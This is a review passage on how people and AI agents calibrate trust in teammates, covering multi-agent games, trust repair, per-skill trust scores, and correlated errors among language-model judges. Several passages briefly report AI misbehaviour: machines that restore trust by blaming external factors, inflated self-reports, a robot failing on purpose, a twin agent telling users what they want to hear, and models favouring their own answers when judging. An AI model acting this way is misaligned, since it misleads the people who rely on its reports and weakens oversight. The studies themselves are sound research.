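In *Trust Between AI Agents* (June 2026), Chen tested how language models respond when a teammate's errors are harmful and hard to trace. In Chen's game, four agents try to escape from a room. Each holds one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the password needs all four answers. An agent can see who has endorsed an answer to another agent's puzzle, but not the answer itself.

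In each round, an agent can pass, spend one of its four coins to see and solve someone else's puzzle, or volunteer a password. The right password frees all the survivors, who keep their remaining coins as their score. A wrong password kills the agent that volunteered it. If nobody volunteers a password, the game eliminates one agent at random, so agents who keep checking puzzles risk elimination as well as using up their coins.

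Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that set when it would answer wrongly. The other agents were not told about D's errors, so they had to infer them from conflicting endorsements or from the death of an agent that had volunteered a wrong password.

Some models check a lot whatever their teammates do. Chen therefore compared each model with a version that reasoned normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier ones. If the model with memory checked less, Chen counted the difference as trust. Strictly, checking less shows reliance rather than trust, but this comparison rules out general caution as the explanation.

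| Model | Checks per game: no memory | Checks per game: D always right | Checks per game: D wrong in first game | Share aimed at D: no memory | Share aimed at D: after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
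| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

When D was always right, four of the six models checked roughly 60% to 85% less than their memoryless versions did. GPT-5.4 mini checked about 40% less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. These totals include checks on every teammate, so they reflect trust in the team as well as in D.

After D's error, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed far more of their checks at D. Chen concludes that the two Claude models instead became more suspicious of the whole team. The evidence is clearer for Opus, which made more checks than when D was always right and aimed about half of the extra ones at teammates that had made no error. Sonnet checked no more after one early error than when D was always right. When D failed twice after three good games, Sonnet checked more, but most of the extra checks were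 on D.

Spreading suspicion can be reasonable when the team doesn't know who made the error. A wrong password shows that at least one answer was wrong but not which one, just as a lost parcel doesn't show who lost it. Spreading suspicion is wasteful once the team has found the culprit.

Two errors close together did more lasting damage to trust in a teammate than two errors spread apart. When teammate D was wrong in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks in the other games at D, compared with 24% when D was wrong in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks barely differed, so the timing mainly affected whom the models checked.

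A beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.9 would rank these two records in the opposite order. After 11 games, the score would be 0.80 with errors in games 1 and 2, and 0.79 with errors in games 1 and 5, because the error in game 5 is more recent. The models' reaction has some justification, since consecutive errors can be a sign of a lasting fault, such as a broken camera. But D then gave nine correct answers in a row, which is good evidence that any such fault had gone.

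GPT-5.1 earned the most coins in every scenario and Gemini 2.5 Flash the fewest. When D made errors, 99% of the deaths among Flash's agents happened because nobody volunteered. The ranking of the other models depended on D's record. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 3.79 coins per game with a perfect partner and Sonnet earned 3.08, but after D made two early errors, Gemini earned 1.92 and Sonnet 2.71. These results depend on the game's harsh penalty for delay. A relief team that could safely wait an hour before dropping a parcel would have more reason to check.

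Chen ran only five games per model with a perfect partner and ten games with each schedule of errors. The puzzles were simple arithmetic, and D could not react to the others' suspicion. All three companies have since released newer models, which may respond differently.

### When a teammate catches the error

Some errors are corrected before they ruin the result. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine they were patients having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. Each watched a video in which a technician made either two errors or none. In one version the technician checked a reference book, in another an AI system monitored the scan automatically, and in the third the technician asked the AI for help. The technician corrected every error, the AI was always right and the scan always succeeded.

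The researchers combined the results with data from 157 people in an earlier experiment on academic advising. Errors lowered all eight ratings of the human expert. Average general trust was 68 out of 100 with errors and 79 without, and rated expertise was 5.05 out of 7 compared with 5.81. Rated benevolence also fell, from 5.91 to 5.58, although an error such as losing sight of a vein does little to suggest ill will.

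Trust in the AI did not change significantly after errors, so the AI gained no detectable credit for catching them. Ratings of the expert and AI as a team did not change significantly either, but they were slightly lower after errors, so the experiment may have missed a small effect. Kim and colleagues also did not test directly whether errors affected trust in the expert more than trust in the AI.

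A model that recorded only final outcomes would have given the technician a perfect score. People noticed the errors and rightly treated them as evidence about the technician, who might one day work without a checker. A fair record would contain two failures for the technician, two successes for whoever caught the errors and one success for the team.

How the AI joined the work also affected the technician's reputation. In the medical experiment, rated expertise averaged 5.71 with automatic monitoring, 4.99 when the technician asked for help and 4.61 with the book. Some participants took a request for help as a sign of inexperience, while others thought it conscientious. If a score penalised such requests, technicians would have a reason to stop asking. The participants were online volunteers watching a simulation, so real patients might judge differently.

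### Errors by an agent that represents a colleague

Attribution becomes harder when a machine speaks for a person. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, discuss "twin agents", which represent a particular colleague's knowledge and views while that colleague is away. Suppose the coordinator is asleep, and her twin agent tells a labeller that she would oppose any delivery near the school. The labeller finds this surprising. Andersson and Elmqvist describe three possible explanations:

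- Schema gap: the agent has an incomplete or inaccurate picture of the coordinator.
- Epistemic gap: the labeller doesn't know the coordinator's real view, which the agent may have represented correctly.
- Model artifact: the language model made something up, told the labeller what it predicted the labeller would like to hear, or drifted from its role.

All three look the same to the labeller. If the advice turns out badly, the labeller may trust the coordinator less for an opinion she never held. Doubting the agent can also feel like doubting the coordinator, which may discourage people from raising the problem.

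Andersson and Elmqvist go further and argue that colleagues cannot learn when such an agent is likely to be wrong, because they have no independent access to the person's views. This seems too strong when the person will be available the next morning. The team could then ask the coordinator and her agent the same questions and compare the answers, though this would use some of the time the agent was meant to save.

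Their proposed remedy is a form of provenance in which the agent distinguishes the person's own words from its inferences and links its claims to something the person wrote. If the coordinator wrote "no drops near the school" in her notes, the labeller can read it there. If the agent inferred the rule from her general caution, an error should count against the agent and not against her. The proposal comes from early design work, and the researchers have not yet tested it in an experiment.

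### Repairing trust or asking less of it

After an error, a machine can apologise, explain what went wrong, promise to do better or try to fix the damage. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews experiments in which detailed explanations worked better than generic ones, and an explanation combined with an apology was among the most effective responses. People also trusted a robot more if it tried to repair a fault, even imperfectly, than if it did nothing.

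Other evidence suggests that trust repair has limits. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites an experiment with repeated failures in which no repair strategy restored trust to its original level. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, and a failure after a promise lowers trust more sharply than a failure after a simpler response. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an apology recovered some trust, but the robot's successes and failures mattered more.

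These experiments test ways to raise people's trust, not whether the machine deserves it. An apology alone is no evidence that the next delivery will go better. An explanation is useful evidence if it is true and the cause has gone, for example if mud covered the lens and somebody has cleaned it. But *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation experiment in which the most effective explanation was that external factors were to blame. A designer who cared only about restoring trust would therefore have a reason to make the machine blame external factors whether or not they caused the error.

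Later success is better evidence. Under the beta score, a member with a score of m needs m / (1 − m) successes to return to that score after one failure. The length of the record doesn't change this number, because a longer record reduces both the fall from a failure and the rise from each success. A score of 0.90 takes nine successes to recover, and a score of 0.99 takes 99. If a person's trust falls three times as much for a failure as it rises for a success, as in the earlier example of unequal weights, recovering a score of 0.90 would take 27 successes.

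In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) question whether a team always needs to restore trust. They propose keeping trust merely sufficient for the task, which they call "satisficing". The team can raise trust when it is too low, or lower it with a warning when the machine is reaching its limits. It can also give a person more control, so that the task requires less trust.

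Suppose a successful delivery earns 1 point and a lost parcel loses 9. Dropping parcels without a check is worthwhile only if the planning agent succeeds more than 90% of the time. If a labeller checks every drop point and stops two-thirds of the bad deliveries without losing any points, the required rate falls to 75%. A planning agent with 22 successes and one failure has a score of 0.92. Another failure lowers its score to 0.88, so the team starts checking. After four successes, the score is back to 0.90 and the team no longer needs the checks. Returning to 0.92 would take 12 successes in total.

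*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions* similarly recommends that a robot switch to a more cautious mode or ask for human confirmation after repeated errors. Its participants became less willing to reallocate tasks after as few as two errors. A fixed limit of two would sometimes punish bad luck, since a machine that is right 95% of the time has a 26% chance of making at least two errors in 20 tasks. For a machine that is right 80% of the time, the chance is 93%. Extra checking is a proportionate response to such imperfect evidence, because it barely hinders a reliable machine and helps distinguish it from a less reliable one.

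Trust can be high enough for a task and still be misplaced. If the coordinator trusts the planning agent at 0.95 and the task requires 0.90, nothing appears to need repair, even if the agent succeeds only 70% of the time. Webb and Hunt's framework allows for dampening, but the team must first notice that its trust exceeds the agent's reliability. People may also react more abruptly than a threshold implies. In an experiment by the same research group, two robots stopped responding to the person working with them, and one participant said afterwards, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust."

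## How can a model represent what each teammate can and cannot do?

If the classifier mistakes brown water for ploughed fields, its score should fall for muddy landscapes and stay the same for roads, which requires more than one score. Suppose the classifier labels 98% of road images correctly but only 58% of rooftops. If four in five images show roads and the rest show rooftops, its overall accuracy is 90%. A planning agent with one score for each teammate would send every image to the classifier rather than to a labeller who gets 85% of both kinds right. Sending the rooftops to the labeller instead would raise the team's accuracy to 95%.

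The 90% also depends on the mix of images. If the mission moves into a town where four images in five show rooftops, the classifier's accuracy will fall to 66%, even though the classifier has not changed.

### How uneven current models are

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions came in families of four, an original and three close variants, and each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers calculated the chance that a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each.

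The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their chance of getting all 16 right averaged 86%. The difference was larger for lower-ranked models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, got 91% right on a single try but had a 63% chance of getting all 16 right.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, had a single-try accuracy of 97.8%. If its errors were random, it would have a 70% chance of giving 16 correct answers in 16 tries. The actual figure was 92%, because it mostly failed the same few questions every time. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions that it got right on some tries. A team can learn not to give a model the questions it always fails, but it needs to check the model's answer every time on questions the model only sometimes gets right.

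The models were also uneven across subjects. The table shows the chance of 16 correct answers.

| Model | Maths and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |

Working without tools, people were least accurate on maths and algorithms (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%), while the models averaged 98% on maths and algorithms and 83% on vision. The people and the models answered somewhat different sets of questions, so only the order of subjects within each group is comparable. Still, a labeller who judges what a model can do by what they find easy will often be wrong.

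These error rates are probably higher than a team would see in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. People were right 91% of the time on a single try at the original questions in the final set, but nobody measured how consistently they would answer the variants.

### Keeping a score for each skill

A model can keep a separate score for each kind of task, but each score then rests on less evidence. A hundred checked answers give a fairly precise overall score, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Spread over ten skills, they give ten scores with standard deviations of about 0.12, which is often too imprecise for choosing between two teammates.

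Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study a compromise called skill-conditional trust. Each agent has a separate score for each skill, and the score borrows some evidence from related skills:

- trust in the target skill = sum of (w × n × o) / sum of (w × n)

Both sums run over all the agent's skills. For each skill, n is the number of times the agent has tried it and o is the share of those tries that succeeded. The weight w is 1 for the target skill and 0 for unrelated skills. For related skills, w is a number between 0 and 1 called the borrowing strength.

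Suppose an agent has succeeded once in two tries at labelling rooftops and 18 times in 20 at the related skill of labelling roads. Without borrowing, its score for rooftops is 0.50. With full pooling, it is 19/22, or 0.86. With a borrowing strength of 0.1, the 20 tries at roads count as two tries at rooftops, and the score is (1 + 1.8) / (2 + 2) = 0.70. Direct evidence soon outweighs the borrowed evidence. If the agent then labels ten of the next 20 rooftops correctly, its score falls to (11 + 1.8) / (22 + 2) = 0.53.

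Xia and Wang simulated 12 agents with four skills, in two related groups, to find out when borrowing helps a team choose the right agent. They measured how far the chosen agent's true ability fell short of the best available agent's. When the agents differed widely and had tried each skill only once, the average shortfall was 0.107 with borrowing and 0.176 without. A borrowing strength of only 0.1 gave most of the benefit.

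Borrowing helped only when three conditions held together:

- The agents differed from each other. If they are much alike, one overall score is good enough.
- There was little evidence for each skill. With plenty of evidence, direct scores are accurate without help.
- The skills were related. When they were unrelated, borrowing across them made the choices slightly worse than using direct evidence alone.

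The last problem has a remedy, which is to estimate from the agents' own records which skills go together and borrow only between those.

The gain was smaller with real agents. Xia and Wang used published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, such as payments and music. The best single agent succeeded on 48.8% of the tasks. Choosing the best agent for each app raised this to 54.2%, and choosing the best for each task with hindsight would have raised it to 79.8%. On a graded score from 0 to 1, choosing the best agent for each app averaged 0.784, compared with 0.743 for the best single agent, a gain of 0.041.

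Even this gain may be partly luck. Xia and Wang chose the best agent for each app and measured its success on the same tasks, so the separate choices could hardly have done worse than a single choice. With about 24 tasks per app, some agents will look like specialists by chance. When they split the tasks by difficulty, leaving 9 to 12 per app, the gain in the graded score rose to between 0.059 and 0.089. On a harder set with about 48 tasks per app, it fell to 0.010. They attribute the pattern to how closely the skills were related in each set, but luck would also produce larger gains in smaller samples. Choosing the agents on half of the tasks and testing them on the other half would separate the two explanations.

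The comparison also didn't use borrowing, so it shows at most that separate scores can be useful, not that the pooling formula works on real agents. The 14 agents used language models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may be more or less specialised.

A model's performance can still be uneven within a single skill. In *Humanity's First Exam*, when one of the 12 best models failed any of a family of four near-identical questions, it usually failed only one. A score for "counting objects" still averages results from pictures the model always counts correctly and pictures it never counts correctly.

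### When an easy skill vouches for a hard one

Borrowing evidence from related skills has a drawback when an agent has never tried the target skill. All the evidence in the formula then comes from related skills, and the borrowing strength cancels out. An agent with 18 successes in 20 attempts on roads and no experience of rooftops gets 1.8/2 = 0.90 for rooftops. A teammate with the same record on roads and one success in two attempts on rooftops gets 0.70. The untested agent ranks higher because it has no recorded failures on rooftops.

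Xia and Wang found that an agent with a good record on an easy skill could in this way win work that it could not do, ahead of agents that had shown they could do it. Someone could exploit this deliberately, but it can also happen when everyone is honest. A new classifier might have an excellent record only because its supplier tested it on dry roads in sunshine.

Their partial remedy is to allow no borrowing until an agent has a direct result on the target skill. In their tests, this stopped untested agents from taking the work and kept the useful part of borrowing. But one direct result permits borrowing even if it was a failure, so an agent that failed on its only rooftop would still score 1.8/3 = 0.60 because of its results on roads.

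Adding the Beta system's imaginary success and failure would also reduce the problem. The untested agent would then score (1 + 1.8) / (2 + 2) = 0.70 instead of 0.90. This helps less as the agent's record on easy tasks grows. With 180 successes in 200 attempts on roads, the score would rise back to 0.86.

Refusing to use evidence from one task to judge another also disadvantages an honest newcomer, whose skill with roads is probably some evidence of skill with rooftops. The relief team could give the newcomer ten rooftop images with known labels before assigning it real ones. This takes little effort when somebody can check the answers. Xia and Wang restrict their method to tasks whose results a program can check, which excludes work such as summarising or translating a report.

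### Learning where a machine goes wrong

People working with a machine need to know when it is likely to be wrong, which is more specific than a score. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, study how people learn a machine's error boundary, the conditions under which its output becomes incorrect. In their game, a player and an AI called Marvin decide whether objects on an assembly line are defective. Marvin is right 80% of the time. A player who accepts Marvin's answer earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong, while a player who works out the answer alone earns nothing.

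A player who always accepts earns nothing on average, because 0.8 × 4 equals 0.2 × 16. But Marvin's errors follow a pattern, so it might be wrong about every blue square, for example. A player who learns this can accept everything else and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. Bansal and colleagues found that players learned the pattern more easily when it involved fewer features and when Marvin's errors were not random.

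Under these payoffs, the player earns more when the machine's errors are predictable. A machine that was right 90% of the time but erred unpredictably would earn the player only 2 cents per object, less than Marvin does. It would have to be right 96% of the time to match Marvin when the player fully understands Marvin's errors.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a related experiment with a battle game, in which the researchers planted faults in the AI. One fault made it stop attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood the fault switched the AI off at the right moment, and could also use their own units to draw enemies out of that corner so that the fault never occurred. A labeller who knows that the classifier fails on images taken at a low angle could likewise ask the drone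 to fly higher.

The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable but complex one. The arithmetic of Marvin's game partly supports this. But an error boundary can be consistent without being simple. GPT-6.2 Astra failed nearly the same questions every time, yet a person who saw it answer three variants correctly would have had little reason to expect it to fail the fourth.

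### How trust carries over to a new task

Nobody can watch a machine attempt every task, so people guess what it can do from the tasks they have seen. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, showed 32 people either two successes or two failures by a robot and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted it with other tasks. In one part of the experiment, a household robot picked up objects or moved around a room, and in another, a simulated car parked itself or drove through junctions.

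Trust carried over mainly to similar tasks. For the household robot, trust in a new task differed from trust in the observed task by an average of 0.28 points when the tasks were of the same kind and 1.78 points when they were of different kinds. Among people who had seen the car succeed, trust carried over better to easier tasks than to harder ones, differing from trust in the observed task by 1.25 and 2.43 points respectively. For example, someone who has watched a car park between other cars will trust it to park in an empty lot, but will be less convinced that it can park in a crowded lot after seeing it park in an empty one. Failures seemed to carry over more readily to harder tasks, though that result was not statistically significant.

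Scores on a general trust questionnaire correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with people's trust in tasks like those they had seen, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with their trust in a different kind of task.

Soh and colleagues replace the single trust value with a function that gives a value for any task that can be described in words. One version places tasks on a map, with similar tasks close together. When a person watches a teammate do one task, their trust in the teammate on another task changes by an amount that shrinks with the distance d between the tasks, in proportion to e^(−d²). Suppose a success at picking up a bottle raises the underlying trust in that task by 1 unit. It then raises trust in picking up a can, at a distance of 0.5, by 0.78, and trust in crossing a crowded room, at a distance of 2, by 0.02. Tasks that look difficult start with lower values, so people need more evidence before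 they trust a teammate with them. This version and two that used neural networks predicted trust in new tasks better than the prevailing models did.

People can carry over their beliefs about a machine's aims to a new task separately from their beliefs about its ability. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, had 400 people work with a simulated drone that searched for targets, and then decide whether to let it map terrain or fight fires. Mapping needed the same camera skill as the search but involved different priorities, while firefighting needed a different skill but involved the same choice between safe and risky targets. People applied their inferences about the drone's skill and its attitude to risk separately, and their overall trust was not enough to predict whether they would hand over control. A coordinator may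 similarly think the planning agent is competent but reckless, and expect it to be reckless in a job where its competence is irrelevant.

The map that Soh and colleagues estimate plays much the same role as the borrowing strength in skill-conditional trust, but it describes which tasks people think are related, while the borrowing strength should reflect which abilities actually occur together in machines. People will misjudge a machine on tasks where their beliefs differ from the actual pattern.

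### What people infer from a language model's answers

What people expect of a language model differs a good deal from what it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such examples from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs, people saw the two questions as unrelated and kept their original estimate. They were more likely to change it after seeing a wrong answer (predicted probability 0.46) than a right one (0.32).

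Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a more capable model can produce worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user correctly gives the first model only arithmetic problems. The user then sees the second model solve advanced problems, and so gives it all three kinds. If the three kinds are equally common, the first model gets all its problems right and the second gets a third of its problems wrong.

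The researchers found some sign of this in real models. When they weighted right and wrong answers equally, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best of the eight models tested, with a score of 0.569. When they weighted mistakes so heavily that a user would need to be 99% sure of an answer, GPT-4 scored lowest. But the scores then ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and all eight models are now old. *Humanity's First Exam* gives stronger evidence that the problem persists, because the tasks that were hard for the models it tested still differed from those that were hard for people.

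People may also expect machines to be more uniform than they are. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths, and estimated how another person or an AI had done on the same sets. With no feedback, they expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions and another person to beat them by 0.8. They also expected the AI's results to vary less between topics. Someone who expects the same performance on every topic is in effect using one overall score. After 16 sets, people who did get feedback still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions above a similarly accurate person.

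It is less clear whether surprising errors put people off. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors. The errors were in either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

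Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The number of errors also had a modest effect. Bids fell by 6 cents, while the value of a try fell by 20, from 45 cents for a tool that succeeds nine times in ten to 25 for one that succeeds half the time. But people had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so they may have been bidding partly on their own skill.

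Other evidence suggests that people do judge an AI more harshly for errors on easy tasks. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people rated an AI that was meant to spot anyone near a railway line. Ratings fell by about 30 points when it missed a barely visible person, and by about 12 points more when it missed one who was easy to see. Ratings and bids may measure different things, since ratings express an opinion of the machine and bids express a decision to rely on it. In the diagram experiment, too, errors on easy tasks lowered people's stated expectations of AI significantly more than errors on hard tasks did, even though the bids barely differed.

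Anthis and colleagues suggest that what matters is how clearly people can see a machine's limits, whether or not those limits resemble a person's. For example, people don't usually mind that a calculator can't hold a conversation. In their experiment, they showed the diagrams in order of difficulty, which made either pattern easy to notice. They did not vary how easy the pattern was to learn, so the suggestion still needs testing.

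### Machines that report their own limits

A machine could save people much of this guesswork by flagging answers that are likely to be wrong. Current language models differ widely in how often they do this. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Another AI model read the answers to produce these figures, and a second one gave lower figures in the same order.

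Doubt is useful only if it is less common in correct answers than in wrong ones, which the researchers did not examine. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time and expresses doubt in 39% of its wrong answers. If it also expresses doubt in 5% of its right answers, then 29% of its doubtful answers are wrong, compared with 3% of the others, so a labeller could check the doubtful ones first. If it expresses doubt in 39% of its right answers too, its doubtful answers are no more likely to be wrong than the others.

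Self-reports are even less reliable when an agent gets work by claiming to be good. Xia and Wang cite a finding by Prakash that assigning tasks to language-model agents based on their self-reported quality led to worse results than choosing agents at random.

A robot can also demonstrate what it cannot do. In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) designed a robot that shops with a person who knows the shopping list but cannot tell the robot what is on it. Neither can pick up every item. The robot estimates what the person can pick up, so that it doesn't assume an item is off the list just because the person left it on the shelf. It also estimates what the person thinks the robot can pick up, and its program rewards it for making that belief more accurate.

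The robot's reward is the overlap between the person's estimate of its ability and its true ability. If the person thinks the robot has a 90% chance of lifting a jar and the true chance is 20%, the overlap is 0.2 for success plus 0.1 for failure, or 0.3. If the robot shows that it struggles with jars and the person's estimate drops to 30%, the overlap rises to 0.9. In an experiment with 28 people, this robot's teams earned more points, and there was some evidence that people trusted it more. This robot has a reason to fail on purpose only when failing makes the person's estimate more accurate, unlike the simulated robot that dropped bottles it could have carried.

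The value of a warning also depends on who receives it. In *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, Yang and Ma (2026) gave language models a profile of the subjects in which a user could judge an answer. With a computing expert's profile, the models added warnings to 1 of 30 computing questions, all 30 medical and legal questions and 27 of 30 humanities questions. With a literature professor's profile, they added warnings to all 30 computing questions, 22 of the medical and legal questions and none of the humanities questions. No users took part, so the study did not test whether the warnings would make people check answers more carefully.

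These warnings depend on what the user knows and hardly at all on how likely the model is to be wrong. A good rule would use both. If a model is wrong about roads 10% of the time and a labeller who knows the district misses 20% of those errors, 2% of the labels will be wrong after checking. If the model is wrong about roof damage 4% of the time but the labeller misses 90% of those errors, 3.6% will be wrong. The warning should therefore go on roof damage, even though the model is more accurate there.

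## How much is agreement between machines worth?

A labeller who cannot judge roof damage might use a second model to check the first. Suppose each model is wrong about 10% of roofs. If their errors are independent, both are right about 81% of roofs and both are wrong about 1%, so when they agree, they are wrong about 1.2% of the time. If the second model is an exact copy of the first, they always agree and are still wrong 10% of the time.

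Most pairs of models fall somewhere between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models are wrong together:

- both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two models always fail on the same images. With a correlation of 0.6, both models are wrong on 6.4% of roofs. When they agree, they are wrong 6.9% of the time, so the second opinion cuts the error rate by less than a third.

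### The effective number of witnesses

Reputation models gain from extra witnesses because independent errors partly cancel out when the model combines the reports. Errors that all the witnesses share do not cancel out. If every pair of n witnesses has the same correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of a single report, a result that *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies to votes by language models. With independent witnesses it would be 1/n. The correlated group is therefore worth as much as a smaller number of independent witnesses:

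- effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five models with a correlation of ρ = 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent models. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here.

| Witnesses | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
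| Upper limit | None | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

A beta score could use this number to discount reports. In the earlier example of ten witnesses with 80 successes and 20 failures between them, a correlation of 0.6 would shrink the totals to about 12.5 successes and 3 failures and raise the standard deviation from 0.04 to 0.10. TRAVOS would not make this correction, because it checks each witness's past reports separately.

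The formula describes the variance of an average, so it can mislead when a team takes a majority vote instead. Suppose models A, B and C each get two of four questions wrong. In the first group, all three fail on question 1, and A also fails on question 2, B on 3 and C on 4, so the majority vote gets only question 1 wrong. In the second group, A fails on questions 1 and 2, B on 1 and 3, and C on 2 and 3, so the vote gets three questions wrong. Both groups have pairwise correlations of zero and an effective number of three, but the first group's vote is right 75% of the time and the second's 25%.

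Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the models in a group fail together. In Chen's data, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of problems from a maths benchmark, while a standard statistical model fitted to their average correlation predicted 2.1%. This comparison rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that correlations can make a large group look safer than it is.

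### How similar models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

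The 60% is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It is not a value of ρ, which depends on whether the models fail on the same questions. Both matter in a vote, because models that fail together may still split their votes among different wrong answers.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting often failed to pick it.

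Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time; had their errors been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. The panel was right on 72.0% of questions and its best member on 71.8%.

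Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Many of the questions divided those people, so some of the "errors" the judges shared may be defensible readings. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.7 independent judges.

Correlations can be higher still when models estimate quantities. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the average errors of 15 small models correlated at about 0.64 to 0.67, which makes the 15 worth about 1.5 independent models. Repeated answers from one model varied almost independently around that model's average, so asking it again can remove random variation but not its bias. Mistakes in an answer key can also look like shared errors, but removing the 5.5% of questions that were suspect changed the result only slightly.

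### Models that judge their own work

A model that checks its own answer is the extreme case of a correlated witness. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did. All eight models favoured their own answers, including those whose answers ranked among the worst. Revealing which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias.

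Models also favour answers from models similar to themselves. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four older model families, and no judge assessed its own output. An answer received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from judges in the same family as the model that wrote it than from other judges. Familiarity may partly explain this, since allowing for how predictable each judge found the text reduced the estimated effect by 61%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, after allowing for those models' accuracy.

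Much of this has a less suspicious explanation. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often preferred the replacement to the better answer too. This effect accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in earlier experiments, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

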